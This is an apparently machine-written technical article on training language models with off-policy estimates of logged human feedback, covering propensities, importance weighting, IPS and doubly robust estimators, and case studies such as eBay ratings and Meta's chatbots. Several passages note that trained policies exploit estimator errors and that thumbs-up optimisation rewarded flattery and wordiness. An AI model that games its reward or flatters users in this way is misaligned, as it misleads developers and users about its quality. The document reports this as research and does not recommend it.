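# Training a policy to maximise off-policy estimates of human feedback

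## What it means to train on an estimate instead of a reward model

Off-policy training from human feedback is a family of methods for improving a system that answers people, using their reactions to answers from a different system, usually an earlier version. For example, a developer might have a month of logs from an assistant, containing users' questions, the assistant's answers, and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that users gave some of those answers. The developer wants a better model without collecting more ratings. They can use the stored ratings to estimate how many thumbs-up a different model would have earned from the same users, then adjust that model to maximise the estimate.

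Records of a model's answers and their ratings cost almost nothing to collect, but Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, complain that companies mostly use them once, to decide whether to keep a system or replace it. A company could instead update the live model after every rating, but this is risky because some ratings are malicious or unrepresentative, and the model would learn from them before anyone had checked them. Lawrence (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, adds the commercial objections that live updates slow the service down and that a company wants to test a new version before users see it. The ratings are therefore stored and used for training later. Most of the difficulty in the subject arises because the model being trained did not write the answers it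 learns from.

### Policy, log, propensity and value

A policy is a system, such as a language model, that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The user sees only one of an enormous number of possible responses. For example, Kreutzer and colleagues calculate that a translation system with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and outputs 100 tokens long has 30,000^100 possible outputs.

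The log is the record of prompts, responses and feedback. The logging policy is the one that produced those responses, here last month's assistant, and the target policy is the one the developer is evaluating or training. The propensity of a logged response is the logging policy's probability of producing it. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) have the running system store the propensity with the prompt, response and feedback. Many real logs lack it. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), which compares policies for a deployed health coach using its logs, had to reconstruct the propensities afterwards and notes that errors in them can bias the results.

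The value of a policy is the average human feedback it would receive if the developer deployed it on the same prompts. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response, $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ gives to $y$, and $r(x,y)$ for the average feedback people would give to that response. Then

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,].$$

The inner average is over the responses the policy might give to one prompt, and the outer average is over prompts. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as 0, the value is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up.

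A developer who maximises value has chosen to maximise an average, which can rise while some people do worse. On the health coach's logs, the policy of using software tools heavily for every user had the highest average reward. It helped users with high literacy and low self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability to act) but harmed those with low literacy and high self-efficacy.

### The question the log has to answer

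The quantity to estimate is the share of thumbs-up the target policy would have received if it had answered last month's questions. Nobody observed this share, because the logging policy answered those questions. The average rating in the log measures the logging policy's answers instead.

Suppose the assistant answered a certain kind of question briefly 80% of the time and at length 20% of the time, and that users liked 60% of the brief answers and 80% of the long ones. The log would then average 64% thumbs-up, while a target policy with the proportions reversed would have a value of 76%. We can recover the second figure from the old ratings by using the propensities to reweight them. The target policy would give long answers four times as often as the log does and brief answers a quarter as often, so each rating of a long answer should count four times and each rating of a brief answer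 should count a quarter.

Swaminathan and Joachims distinguish two problems with such a log. It over-represents the responses the logging policy favoured, and it contains no feedback on responses users did not see. Reweighting corrects only the first problem. If the assistant never wrote a long answer, reweighting the existing ratings cannot show what users think of long answers.

An A/B test avoids the problem by serving each candidate policy to a share of users and counting their feedback. This works well for a handful of candidates, but training produces thousands of slightly different policies, too many to test live.

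The question is also causal. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) defines value by how each person would react to each text, including texts that person never read. The ratings people gave to what they happened to read can be a poor guide to this value. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes services where users pick the model themselves. A reader who likes concise prose chooses the concise summariser and then rates it generously, so its high score partly reflects who chose it. The paper's remedy needs a small experiment that assigns models at random and a replay of the candidate models on stored prompts. The large log then only makes the estimate more precise. The assistant in the opening case avoids this selection problem as long as it runs a single model and only the recorded prompt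 and the model's own randomness determine which answer a user gets.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model, which developers train to predict the feedback any response would receive. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. People see two responses to a prompt and choose one. The developer fits the reward model to these choices, usually under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. In a second stage, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the average score, minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference policy. No person rates these new responses, so the result depends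 on the reward model scoring them correctly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the need for a separate reward model. For any given reward model, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has an exact formula, and rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry assumption leaves only the policy to fit. Training then runs directly on the logged comparisons and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Lin and colleagues point out that this saves computation, since RLHF has to generate and score new texts at every step. Xu and colleagues point out that DPO depends instead on a correctly specified reference policy.

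Standard DPO can't use the month of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because it needs two responses to the same prompt, and the assistant's users saw one answer each. Single ratings are also far more common than paired responses. Lin and colleagues reported in early 2024 that the Hugging Face hub, a public repository, had thousands of datasets of texts with numerical ratings or similar outcomes, but fewer than 50 of paired responses.

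### Maximising the estimate

The alternative is to maximise an estimate of the target policy's value directly. An off-policy estimator is a formula that calculates this estimate from feedback on the logging policy's responses. Since the log stays fixed, the estimate changes only when the target policy's parameters change. The developer can therefore work out which direction to move each parameter to raise the estimate, move them all slightly, and repeat. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) set up this optimisation for every estimator they propose, and subtract the same kind of drift penalty as RLHF.

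One thing the developer gains is an objective with a meaning. Bhargava and colleagues object that the score in RLHF is latent: it ranks responses, but a score of 3.1 corresponds to nothing anyone can count. Their value is the probability that the policy's first response is the one people prefer. For the assistant it is a share of thumbs-up, and a live test could later confirm or refute a predicted 76%. (After training it will often refute it, because maximising an estimate also maximises whatever errors happen to push it up.)

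Training on an off-policy estimate can still involve a reward model. One standard estimator, the direct method, averages a reward model's predictions over the target policy's responses. Lin and colleagues show that maximising such an estimate is mathematically equivalent to the reward-model part of RLHF, provided the reward model plays the same role in both. Bhargava and colleagues fit their reward model as RLHF does, but then average the probability that a response is preferred instead of its latent score.

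A predictor that fits the log well overall can still be a poor basis for choosing actions. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) gives an example with two actions, which could be two advertisements. The log contains the first a million times and the second a hundred times. If a predictor can't be accurate on both, it will fit the first at the expense of the second. A policy that always picks the action with the higher prediction may still choose the second, even though almost no data supports that prediction.

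The doubly robust estimator keeps the reward model and corrects it. It compares each logged response's actual rating with the predicted one, gives the difference more weight when the target policy's probability of producing that response is higher relative to its propensity, and adds the average weighted difference to the direct method's estimate. Bhargava and colleagues prove that the result is right on average if either the reward model or the propensities are right. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) uses only the weighted ratings, without a reward model. Both estimators differ from RLHF in their correction by logged feedback and propensities, which requires extra bookkeeping from the developer.

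The doubly robust correction may contribute little. Small differences between two language models multiply over a long response, so most logged responses can end up with almost no weight. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, simulated a strong mismatch between the two policies, using simple probability distributions instead of text, and found that the correction became negligible. When that happens, the developer is in effect training on the reward model's predictions.

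### Where the approach comes from

Bhargava and colleagues trace IPS, which weights each observation by the inverse of its probability of being sampled, to a 1952 paper on sampling by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. For example, a survey that interviews one city household in ten and one rural household in two can estimate a national total if it counts each city answer ten times and each rural answer twice. According to Xu and colleagues, the doubly robust estimator came from later statistical work on missing data and causal effects.

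Advertising and search made the problem commercial. Strehl and colleagues start with a search company that earns money when a user clicks on an advertisement but never learns whether that user would have clicked on a different one. Swaminathan and Joachims then used gradient descent to train a policy from an infinite family. Earlier work with propensities, they say, scored a small set of candidate policies and picked the best by exhaustive search.

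Researchers next applied the approach to text, starting with translation. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, used logged feedback to adapt translation systems to TED talks and news articles, and gained up to 2 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference translation. The feedback was simulated, with BLEU scores standing in for people's ratings. Later work on semantic parsing (turning questions into database queries) and dialogue used feedback from real people. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put chat models online, recorded cues such as laughter and sentiment, trained on the stored conversations, and had 80 users rate the result. Their algorithms belong to a related family, but the plan is much the same.

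For large language models, direct work on this begins in 2024, with small experiments. Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on ratings of texts and judged the outcome mainly with GPT-4. Bhargava and colleagues tested their estimates with two language models on 500 prompts, but tried the training only on synthetic problems with seven possible responses. Xiang and colleagues observe that more recent work on language models uses such estimators mainly to build training objectives and seldom to evaluate models. In *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026) name an old obstacle as their first challenge: a system generating text concentrates on a tiny fraction of what it could have written, so the log contains little information about the rest.

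A developer with a month of ratings would first use the log to recover the propensities, find out which responses it covers and decide how far to trust the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The developer would then choose an estimator, for single ratings or for comparisons, and train the language model on it. The policy will learn to exploit the estimator's errors, so the developer has to know what they look like and keep the policy close to what the log supports. Given these difficulties, it makes sense to ask whether an ordinary reward model would have worked better. Before release, the developer would check the trained policy on evidence that wasn't used to train it.

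## Preparing the log: propensities, coverage and the quality of the feedback

To train on the month of ratings, the developer needs five things about each answer: the prompt, the exact response, its propensity, the feedback, and the version of the model that wrote it. The prompt needs to include everything the model received, including the developer's standing instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the system looked up, because all of it affects the probability of the response. The response is best stored as tokens, since different token sequences can spell the same text and each has its own probability.

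An advertising dataset is a good example of careful logging. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released a log of 103 million banners from Criteo, a company that shows users adverts for products they may want to buy. Criteo's system drew the products for each banner at random, one at a time, with higher-scoring products more likely to be drawn. It stored the products shown, the probability of drawing them and any clicks. The logging policy stayed the same throughout. To save space, the team kept every banner that got a click but only a random tenth of the rest, so each unclicked banner has to count ten times in any average. A company that deletes part of its unrated chat history would need to record the fraction it kept for the same reason.

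### Why a recomputed propensity can be wrong

If the log has no propensities, the developer can calculate them by running each logged response through the old model again and multiplying the token probabilities. The calculation must use the same decoding settings as the live service, including temperature, which controls how predictable the model's choices are. If a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, it gives them about 78%, 20% and 2% at temperature 0.5. If a response has ten tokens that each have the first of these probabilities, assuming the wrong one of the two temperatures makes its calculated propensity wrong by a factor of about 14.

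Many services also truncate, which means discarding the least likely tokens at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. If the service in this example discarded the 10% token, the other two would rise to 67% and 33%. If the developer recomputes the propensity of a response that users saw and gets zero, the developer has the settings wrong.

Even with the right settings, the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware or at a different numerical precision. Random errors partly cancel, but a 1% error in the same direction at every token grows to a factor of seven over 200 tokens. Recomputing the propensity also fails if the service writes several drafts and shows the one a filter ranks highest, because the propensity then depends on the filter as well as the model. Storing the propensity when the system writes the answer avoids most of these problems.

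Logs from a live service usually mix several models, because companies update their models and run A/B tests. *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2019) starts from a method that uses each record's probability under the model that produced it. Suppose an old model wrote an answer that it had a 1% chance of writing, and its successor had a 50% chance of writing the same answer. Crediting the answer to the successor would make the answer's importance weight fifty times too small.

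Pooling can make the estimate less precise even when every propensity is right. If one of the old models differs greatly from the target policy, its records can have such extreme weights that the estimate would be more precise without them. He et al. describe a better remedy than discarding these records, which is to count records for less if they come from a model that makes the estimate noisier.

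### Overlap and deterministic logging

Overlap requires the logging policy to have had some chance of producing every response the target policy may give. Criteo could meet this condition by choosing products at random, since a poor banner does little harm. Kreutzer and colleagues point out that language systems in production tend to show only the most likely output, to avoid showing users a worse one. With this deterministic logging, the response shown has a propensity of 1 and every other response 0. The assistant in the earlier example would then have given only brief answers, and the log would contain no ratings of long ones to reweight.

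Kreutzer and colleagues cite proofs that learning from a log collected without exploration is impossible in general. Such logs still contain some accidental variety, because similar prompts can get differently worded answers. A learner can then compare how users rated the same word in different contexts. Researchers have therefore adapted estimators to these deterministic logs, though training can exploit these estimators too.

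Chat assistants that sample their answers do explore, but truncation leaves surprisingly large gaps in the log. Suppose the service discards 5% of the probability at each token, and the target policy is the same model without truncation. The target has a 95% chance of choosing a permitted token at each step, so it has only a 0.6% chance of choosing a hundred in a row. The other 99.4% of its hundred-token responses could not have appeared in the log. To restore overlap, the developer has to limit the target policy to tokens the logging policy would have allowed.

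### Importance weights should average 1

A developer can check propensities and overlap without new data by testing whether the weights in the log average about 1. In the example of brief and long answers, the average is 0.8 × ¼ for the brief ones plus 0.2 × 4 for the long ones, or 1. If the developer had wrongly recorded the propensity of long answers as 40%, their weight would have been 2 and the average 0.6.

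The same holds for any target policy $\pi$ and logging policy $\pi_0$, as long as there is overlap:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 1.$$

If the logging policy could not have produced some of the target policy's responses, the sum omits them, and the expected average importance weight is the target's total probability for the remaining responses. Under deterministic logging, the average weight is the target's average probability for the responses shown.

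Lefortier and colleagues ran the check on banners with one to six products. For a target policy that chose products uniformly at random, the average weight was 0.98 with one product, 0.93 with two, 0.37 with five and 0.51 with six. The 99% confidence interval for five products was about 0.26 to 0.49, which excludes 1, even though Criteo's system had overlap and had stored its own propensities. This is probably because a few extremely rare banners contribute much of the expected average, and a sample usually misses them. The smallest propensity among the six-product banners was less than one in a thousand trillion, in a sample that represented about 130 million banners. An average well below 1 can mean wrong propensities or missing overlap, but it can also mean that the target policy differs too much from the logging policy for a log of that size.

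An average of 1 is weak evidence that the recorded probabilities are correct if the two policies are very similar. If the policies are identical and the developer uses the same recorded probabilities for both, every weight is exactly 1, however wrong those probabilities are. The check is more informative when the target policy differs moderately from the logging policy, and when the developer runs it on separate slices of the log. Criteo's team sliced by number of products; for a language model, response length and model version are the natural choices. The formula doesn't include the feedback, so a log of meaningless ratings can pass the check.

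### Who rates, and which answers they see

Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 users and satisfies 800 of them. If 1% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the log will contain 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. The approval rate in the log will be 29%, even though the assistant satisfied 80% of users. Importance weights can't correct this, because they are computed from the propensity, which is the chance of showing the answer, not the chance that the user rates it.

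Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a production system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true quality of 83%. Both figures come from an earlier filing of theirs, and the 83% is the result of a correction, so they are poor evidence of how large the bias usually is. The paper's main test is a simulation that treats GPT-4's scores in a public dataset as the truth and gives users increasingly uneven rating habits, up to a ratio of 30 to 1. The raw average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43 percentage points.

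Morandi and Viswanathan's correction groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each topic, and weights the topics by their share of all conversations, including unrated ones, so the developer has to keep those too. It came within 4 to 13 points of the truth, but only when they also supplied rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Without these assumptions, similar models missed by 22 to 33 points, because bad answers rated by even-handed users can produce the same counts as good answers rated mainly by people with complaints. The counts alone can't separate these two cases, although Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can get the missing information from the feedback channel. A developer would need outside knowledge, for example from asking a random sample of users to rate an answer.

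The concise summariser's high score was a case of confounding, in which one cause affects both the answer a user gets and the rating they give. The same happens if paying customers get a newer model and also rate more generously. The developer can record each customer's plan and compare only customers on the same plan, but can't adjust for causes nobody recorded. If chance alone decides which answer a user sees, generous and harsh raters are spread evenly across the answers. Random assignment doesn't remove the bias that arises when users choose whether to rate, because they make that choice after seeing the answer.

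Meta encountered several of these problems in its social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, and concluded that these models were unsuitable for direct optimisation. Users often ignored a clarifying question and gave their thumbs-up to the final answer, so the thumbs-up model learned to prefer wordy answers over clarifying questions. Users also gave thumbs-ups at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common, so optimising for them rewards flattery. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the rating by recognising the use. The models also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns.

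Only some of these problems carry over to an importance-weighted estimator. The weights should average 1 for each prompt, so users who rate more generously in one kind of conversation add noise to the estimate but do not favour one response over another. Delayed credit is more serious, because the clarifying question has a lower rating in the log than an immediate answer. Nie and colleagues ended up using the predictions only to help rank candidate responses for fine-tuning, and took their main reward from trained annotators' preferences.

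### The eBay ratings

In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tested off-policy training on ratings from eBay shoppers. When a shopper hovered over a product title translated from English to Spanish, eBay showed the original and asked for a rating of one to five stars. The log had 69,412 titles and about 148,000 ratings, and half of the titles had five stars.

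Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. They barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (Spearman's rho of −0.05). For example, shoppers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66. However, experts who disagree this much are an unreliable standard. Three other annotators had an easier task, which was to accept or reject 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings. They agreed with each other more often (kappa 0.45) and accepted only 42.3% of the ratings, mostly high ones. eBay had not told shoppers what the stars meant, and some shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their purchase.

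Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a translation model that had never seen product titles, and measured the results in BLEU.

| Training method | Data used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | General text only | 28.38 |
| Off-policy, self-normalised | Star ratings | 28.19 |
| Off-policy, self-normalised | Star ratings in random order | 28.19 |
| Off-policy with a reward model | Star ratings | 28.41 |
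| Fine-tuning | All rated titles | 34.47 |
| Fine-tuning | Five-star titles | 34.35 |
| Fine-tuning | Random subset of the same size | 34.16 |
| Fine-tuning | All clicked titles from searches | 34.39 |
| Word-by-word query matching | Clicked titles and search queries | 34.52 |

Assigning the star ratings to titles at random did not change the result, so the model had learned nothing useful from them. The version with a reward model raised predicted user satisfaction by 1.49 points over a baseline of 53.93, but BLEU hardly changed and the translations needed more editing. The reward model gave overly high scores to translations with serious faults.

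Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate logged translations, here with some extra reward for resembling them. It gained about six points, but selecting five-star titles did no better than selecting titles at random, and the differences between the three fine-tuned models in the rated log were not statistically significant. The improvement came from training on translated product titles, whatever their ratings. A developer who sees an improvement after fine-tuning on well-rated answers should therefore repeat the training on randomly chosen answers before crediting the ratings.

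The second log contained 164,065 search interactions. In each, a shopper typed a query in Spanish, eBay translated it and searched its English listings, and the shopper clicked on one of the translated titles. The training rewarded words in the translation that matched the query. For example, one shopper searched for a bicycle *candado* (lock), but eBay had translated the word in the title as *cerradura*, so the method would reward *candado* instead. The resulting model's translations included 68.1% of the query words, compared with 46.0% before training and 63.2% after fine-tuning on the same titles without the queries.

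This training worked, unlike training on the star ratings, but only part of the gain came from the feedback. Fine-tuning on the clicked titles alone brought BLEU to 34.39, and using the queries added 0.13. The larger gain was in query matching, which the training rewarded directly. The method also avoids the off-policy problem, because it can score any translation the model produces against a stored query, including translations no shopper saw.

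### Ratings compared with pairwise judgements

The star ratings might have worked better if eBay had collected them under controlled conditions. For *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) recruited 30 university students to judge TED talks machine-translated from German. Sixteen rated 800 translations from one to five, and fourteen chose the better translation in 400 pairs made from the same texts. The researchers shuffled the texts, so the students, unlike many eBay shoppers, did not choose what they judged.

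Agreement was still low, with a Krippendorff's alpha (also 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect) of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairs. When students saw an item again, they agreed with their own earlier judgements more for pairs (0.51) than for ratings (0.40), but with so few people the difference could be chance. Some students were harsher than others. Rescaling each student's ratings to the same average and spread, which can't be done for pairs, raised agreement to 0.28. This is a reason for a log to include an anonymous identifier for each rater.

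Among the most self-consistent students, agreement was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for pairs. Kreutzer and colleagues use these figures in their 2020 overview to argue that ratings are more reliable than comparisons. The figures are weak evidence for that claim because they cover only eight of the sixteen raters and five of the fourteen judges of pairs, and agreement was almost equal before the less consistent students were excluded.

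Ratings were slightly better than pairs for training. A translation model that started at 27.0 BLEU reached 28.1 with a reward model fitted to ratings and 27.8 with one fitted to pairs. Both reward models also learned from 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts, so the gain did not come from the students' feedback alone. Off-policy training directly on the logged ratings reached only 27.5, and replacing the students' ratings with automatic scores against reference translations gave the same result. This suggests that 800 examples were too few, even with clean feedback.

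### Feedback in recent chat logs

According to Morandi and Viswanathan, users explicitly rate at most a few percent of conversations with deployed assistants. Researchers have therefore looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages, such as complaints or rephrased requests. How much they find depends heavily on how they define feedback. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat, a public log of conversations with GPT models, and found no explicit feedback in about 82% of them and negative feedback in 17%. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) annotated 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted feedback in 165 of 179 follow-up messages. Their definition includes rephrasing a request and asking for missing information, and their sample contains many messages from late in conversations, where feedback is more common.

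Praise is rare in both datasets, and it can reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues also studied LMSYS, a log from a site where people compare chatbots, and found many users praising a model for complying with harmful requests. They report that training a model towards praised responses and away from criticised ones can make it worse. They got better results on a benchmark of short questions when a stronger model rewrote the criticised answers using the content of the complaint, but this didn't help on longer, more complex questions.

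Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation misses its benefits. They gave two models 1,000 answers that real users had criticised and asked them to improve each one, once with the user's comment and once without it. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the comment and 70% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B did so in 53% and 26%. A stronger Gemini model compared the two versions in the cases where only the one written with the comment fixed the problem. It chose the fixed version 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

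These percentages are uncertain because a language model also decided which answers had fixed the problem. Human judgements agreed with the model's only weakly on 65 real examples (kappa 0.24), but strongly on answers where the researchers had deliberately inserted errors (0.81). The test also measured whether the new answer addressed the user's comment, which favours a model that was shown the comment.

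A model judged that only 47.9% of the comments contained advice relevant to everyone asking the same question. The rest were personal. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan. If that user had only given a thumbs-down, it would look the same as a thumbs-down for an incorrect recipe. Averaging ratings from many users would give the vegan's objection proportionate weight, but most prompts in a chat log occur only once and have at most one rating.

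## Estimating value from ratings

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which the logging policy gives with probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The developer has 20 ratings, each a thumbs-up (1) or a thumbs-down (0). The last column below shows the share of all users who would approve of each response. The developer doesn't know these shares.

| Response | Propensity | Times shown | Approvals | True approval rate |
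|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 16 | 10 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.15 | 3 | 2 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

The logging policy's true value is 0.80 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.60. A policy that always gave A would also have a value of 0.60, while one that always gave B would have a value of 0.70, and one that always gave C would have a value of 0.30.

With three responses, the developer could look up how often users approved of each. This doesn't work for a real chat log, where almost every response occurs once. The four estimators below work in both cases. In the formulas, $x_i$, $y_i$ and $r_i$ are the prompt, response and rating in record $i$ of $n$, and $w_i = \pi(y_i \mid x_i)/\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the record's importance weight.

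### The direct method

The direct method averages a reward model's predictions, written $\hat r(x,y)$, over the responses the target policy might give:

$$\hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{y}\pi(y \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,y).$$

A language model has too many possible responses for the developer to compute the inner sum, so the developer samples one or more responses to each prompt from the target policy and averages their predicted ratings. The method needs no propensities, so it can run on a log from an unknown or deterministic policy, although its predictions for responses unlike any in the log are then guesswork.

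The estimate is wrong by the reward model's average error on the target policy's responses. If a reward model predicted 0.6 for A, B and C alike, the direct method would value every policy at 0.60. That is exactly right for a policy that always gives A, but the developer couldn't tell that B is better than C. More ratings wouldn't help if the model were too simple to distinguish the responses. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, add that developers typically fit the reward model without considering the target policy, so the model may be most accurate on responses the target policy seldom gives.

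In return, the estimate has low variance, so it would change little if the developer collected another log of the same size. This can give false confidence, because a biased reward model produces estimates that are consistently wrong.

### Inverse propensity scoring

IPS averages the logged ratings, each multiplied by its importance weight:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,r_i.$$

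For the policy that always gives B, the three B records each have a weight of 1/0.15 = 6.67 and the others have a weight of 0. Users approved of B twice, so the estimate is 2 × 6.67 / 20 = 0.667.

If the developer fixed the target policy before looking at the log, IPS is unbiased, which means that its average over all the logs the developer might have collected equals the true value. Every record has the same expected contribution, so it is enough to check one:

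$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[w\,r] &= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\,r(x,y)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,r(x,y) = V(\pi).
\end{aligned}$$

The propensity cancels between the two lines. This requires correct propensities and overlap.

The proof also assumes that no confounders are missing from the log. In his thesis, *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, Taufiq (2024) describes this as a standard assumption of off-policy evaluation. All four estimators need it, and it fails in cases like Jin and Syrgkanis's concise summariser.

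The table gives the IPS estimates for the 20 records. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimate across logs of this size.

| Target policy | True value | IPS estimate | Typical error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 20 |
| Always A | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.14 | 16 |
| Always B | 0.70 | 0.667 | 0.46 | 3 |
| Always C | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1 |

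Policy C is the worst but has the highest estimate, so a developer who chose a policy by its estimate would choose C. The proof doesn't cover a policy chosen after seeing the log.

### Variance and effective sample size

The estimate for C is wrong by 0.70 even though every condition of the proof holds. It depends on one record with a weight of 20, so a single approval adds 1.0 to the estimate. If the developer collected many logs of 20 ratings, the estimate would be 0 in about 74% of them, 1 in 23%, and 2 or more in the rest. These estimates average to the true value of 0.3, but no single log could give an estimate near it.

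The variance of IPS is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPS}}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[w^2 r^2] - V(\pi)^2\right).$$

If a policy always gives the same response and ratings are 0 or 1, the expectation in the brackets is the approval rate divided by the propensity. This is 0.6/0.80 = 0.75 for A and 0.3/0.05 = 6 for C. Halving a small propensity therefore roughly doubles the variance.

A very large log doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lefortier and colleagues estimated click rates from about 200 million Criteo banners that each showed one product. For the logging policy, the 99% confidence interval was 53.6 clicks per 10,000 banners, plus or minus 0.13. For a policy that chose products uniformly at random, it was 48.0 plus or minus 6.3. The second interval was 49 times wider, about as wide as the logging policy's would be with a log 2,400 times smaller.

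Effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of records:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

It equals $n$ if all the weights are the same and 1 if a single record has all the weight. For the policy that always gives C, it is 20²/20² = 1. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) follows the statistician Art Owen's advice to reject an estimate if the effective sample size is below 1% of the log size. The estimate for C would pass, since 1 is 5% of 20. In a small log, the developer should therefore look at the effective sample size itself as well as the percentage.

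The effective sample size shrinks quickly as responses get longer. Suppose the logging policy chose between two words with equal probability at each token, and the target policy favours one 60% to 40%. Each token multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. After 200 tokens the median weight is about 0.02 and the average squared weight is about 2,550, so a log of 100,000 ratings would have an effective sample size of about 39. This is quite a large difference between two models at every token, but 200 tokens is only a few paragraphs.

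Some of this variance is unnecessary. In *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023) consider the case where a user's rating doesn't depend on the response at all. The average rating would then correctly estimate every policy's value, and importance weights would only add noise. Their estimator replaces each weight with the average weight of records that have the same rating. They prove that, if those averages are known, its variance is never higher than that of IPS. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the developer would need other data to estimate the averages, because computing them from the same log gives exactly the IPS estimate.

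### Self-normalised IPS

Self-normalised IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Self-normalisation doesn't change the estimates above, because each response appears exactly as often as its propensity predicts, so the weights average 1. In another log of 20, C might appear twice and be approved both times. IPS would then estimate the value of always giving C as 2.0, which is impossible for a share of users. Self-normalised IPS would give 1.0, because it is a weighted average of the logged ratings and can't fall outside their range.

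Self-normalising also removes an arbitrary effect of how the developer codes the ratings. If the codes for thumbs-down and thumbs-up change from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2, every rating rises by 1, and so should the estimate. The IPS estimate instead rises by the average weight, which is seldom exactly 1.

Self-normalising adds a small bias, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages, but this bias disappears as the log grows. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* reports that self-normalising worked better in practice than limiting the size of the weights.

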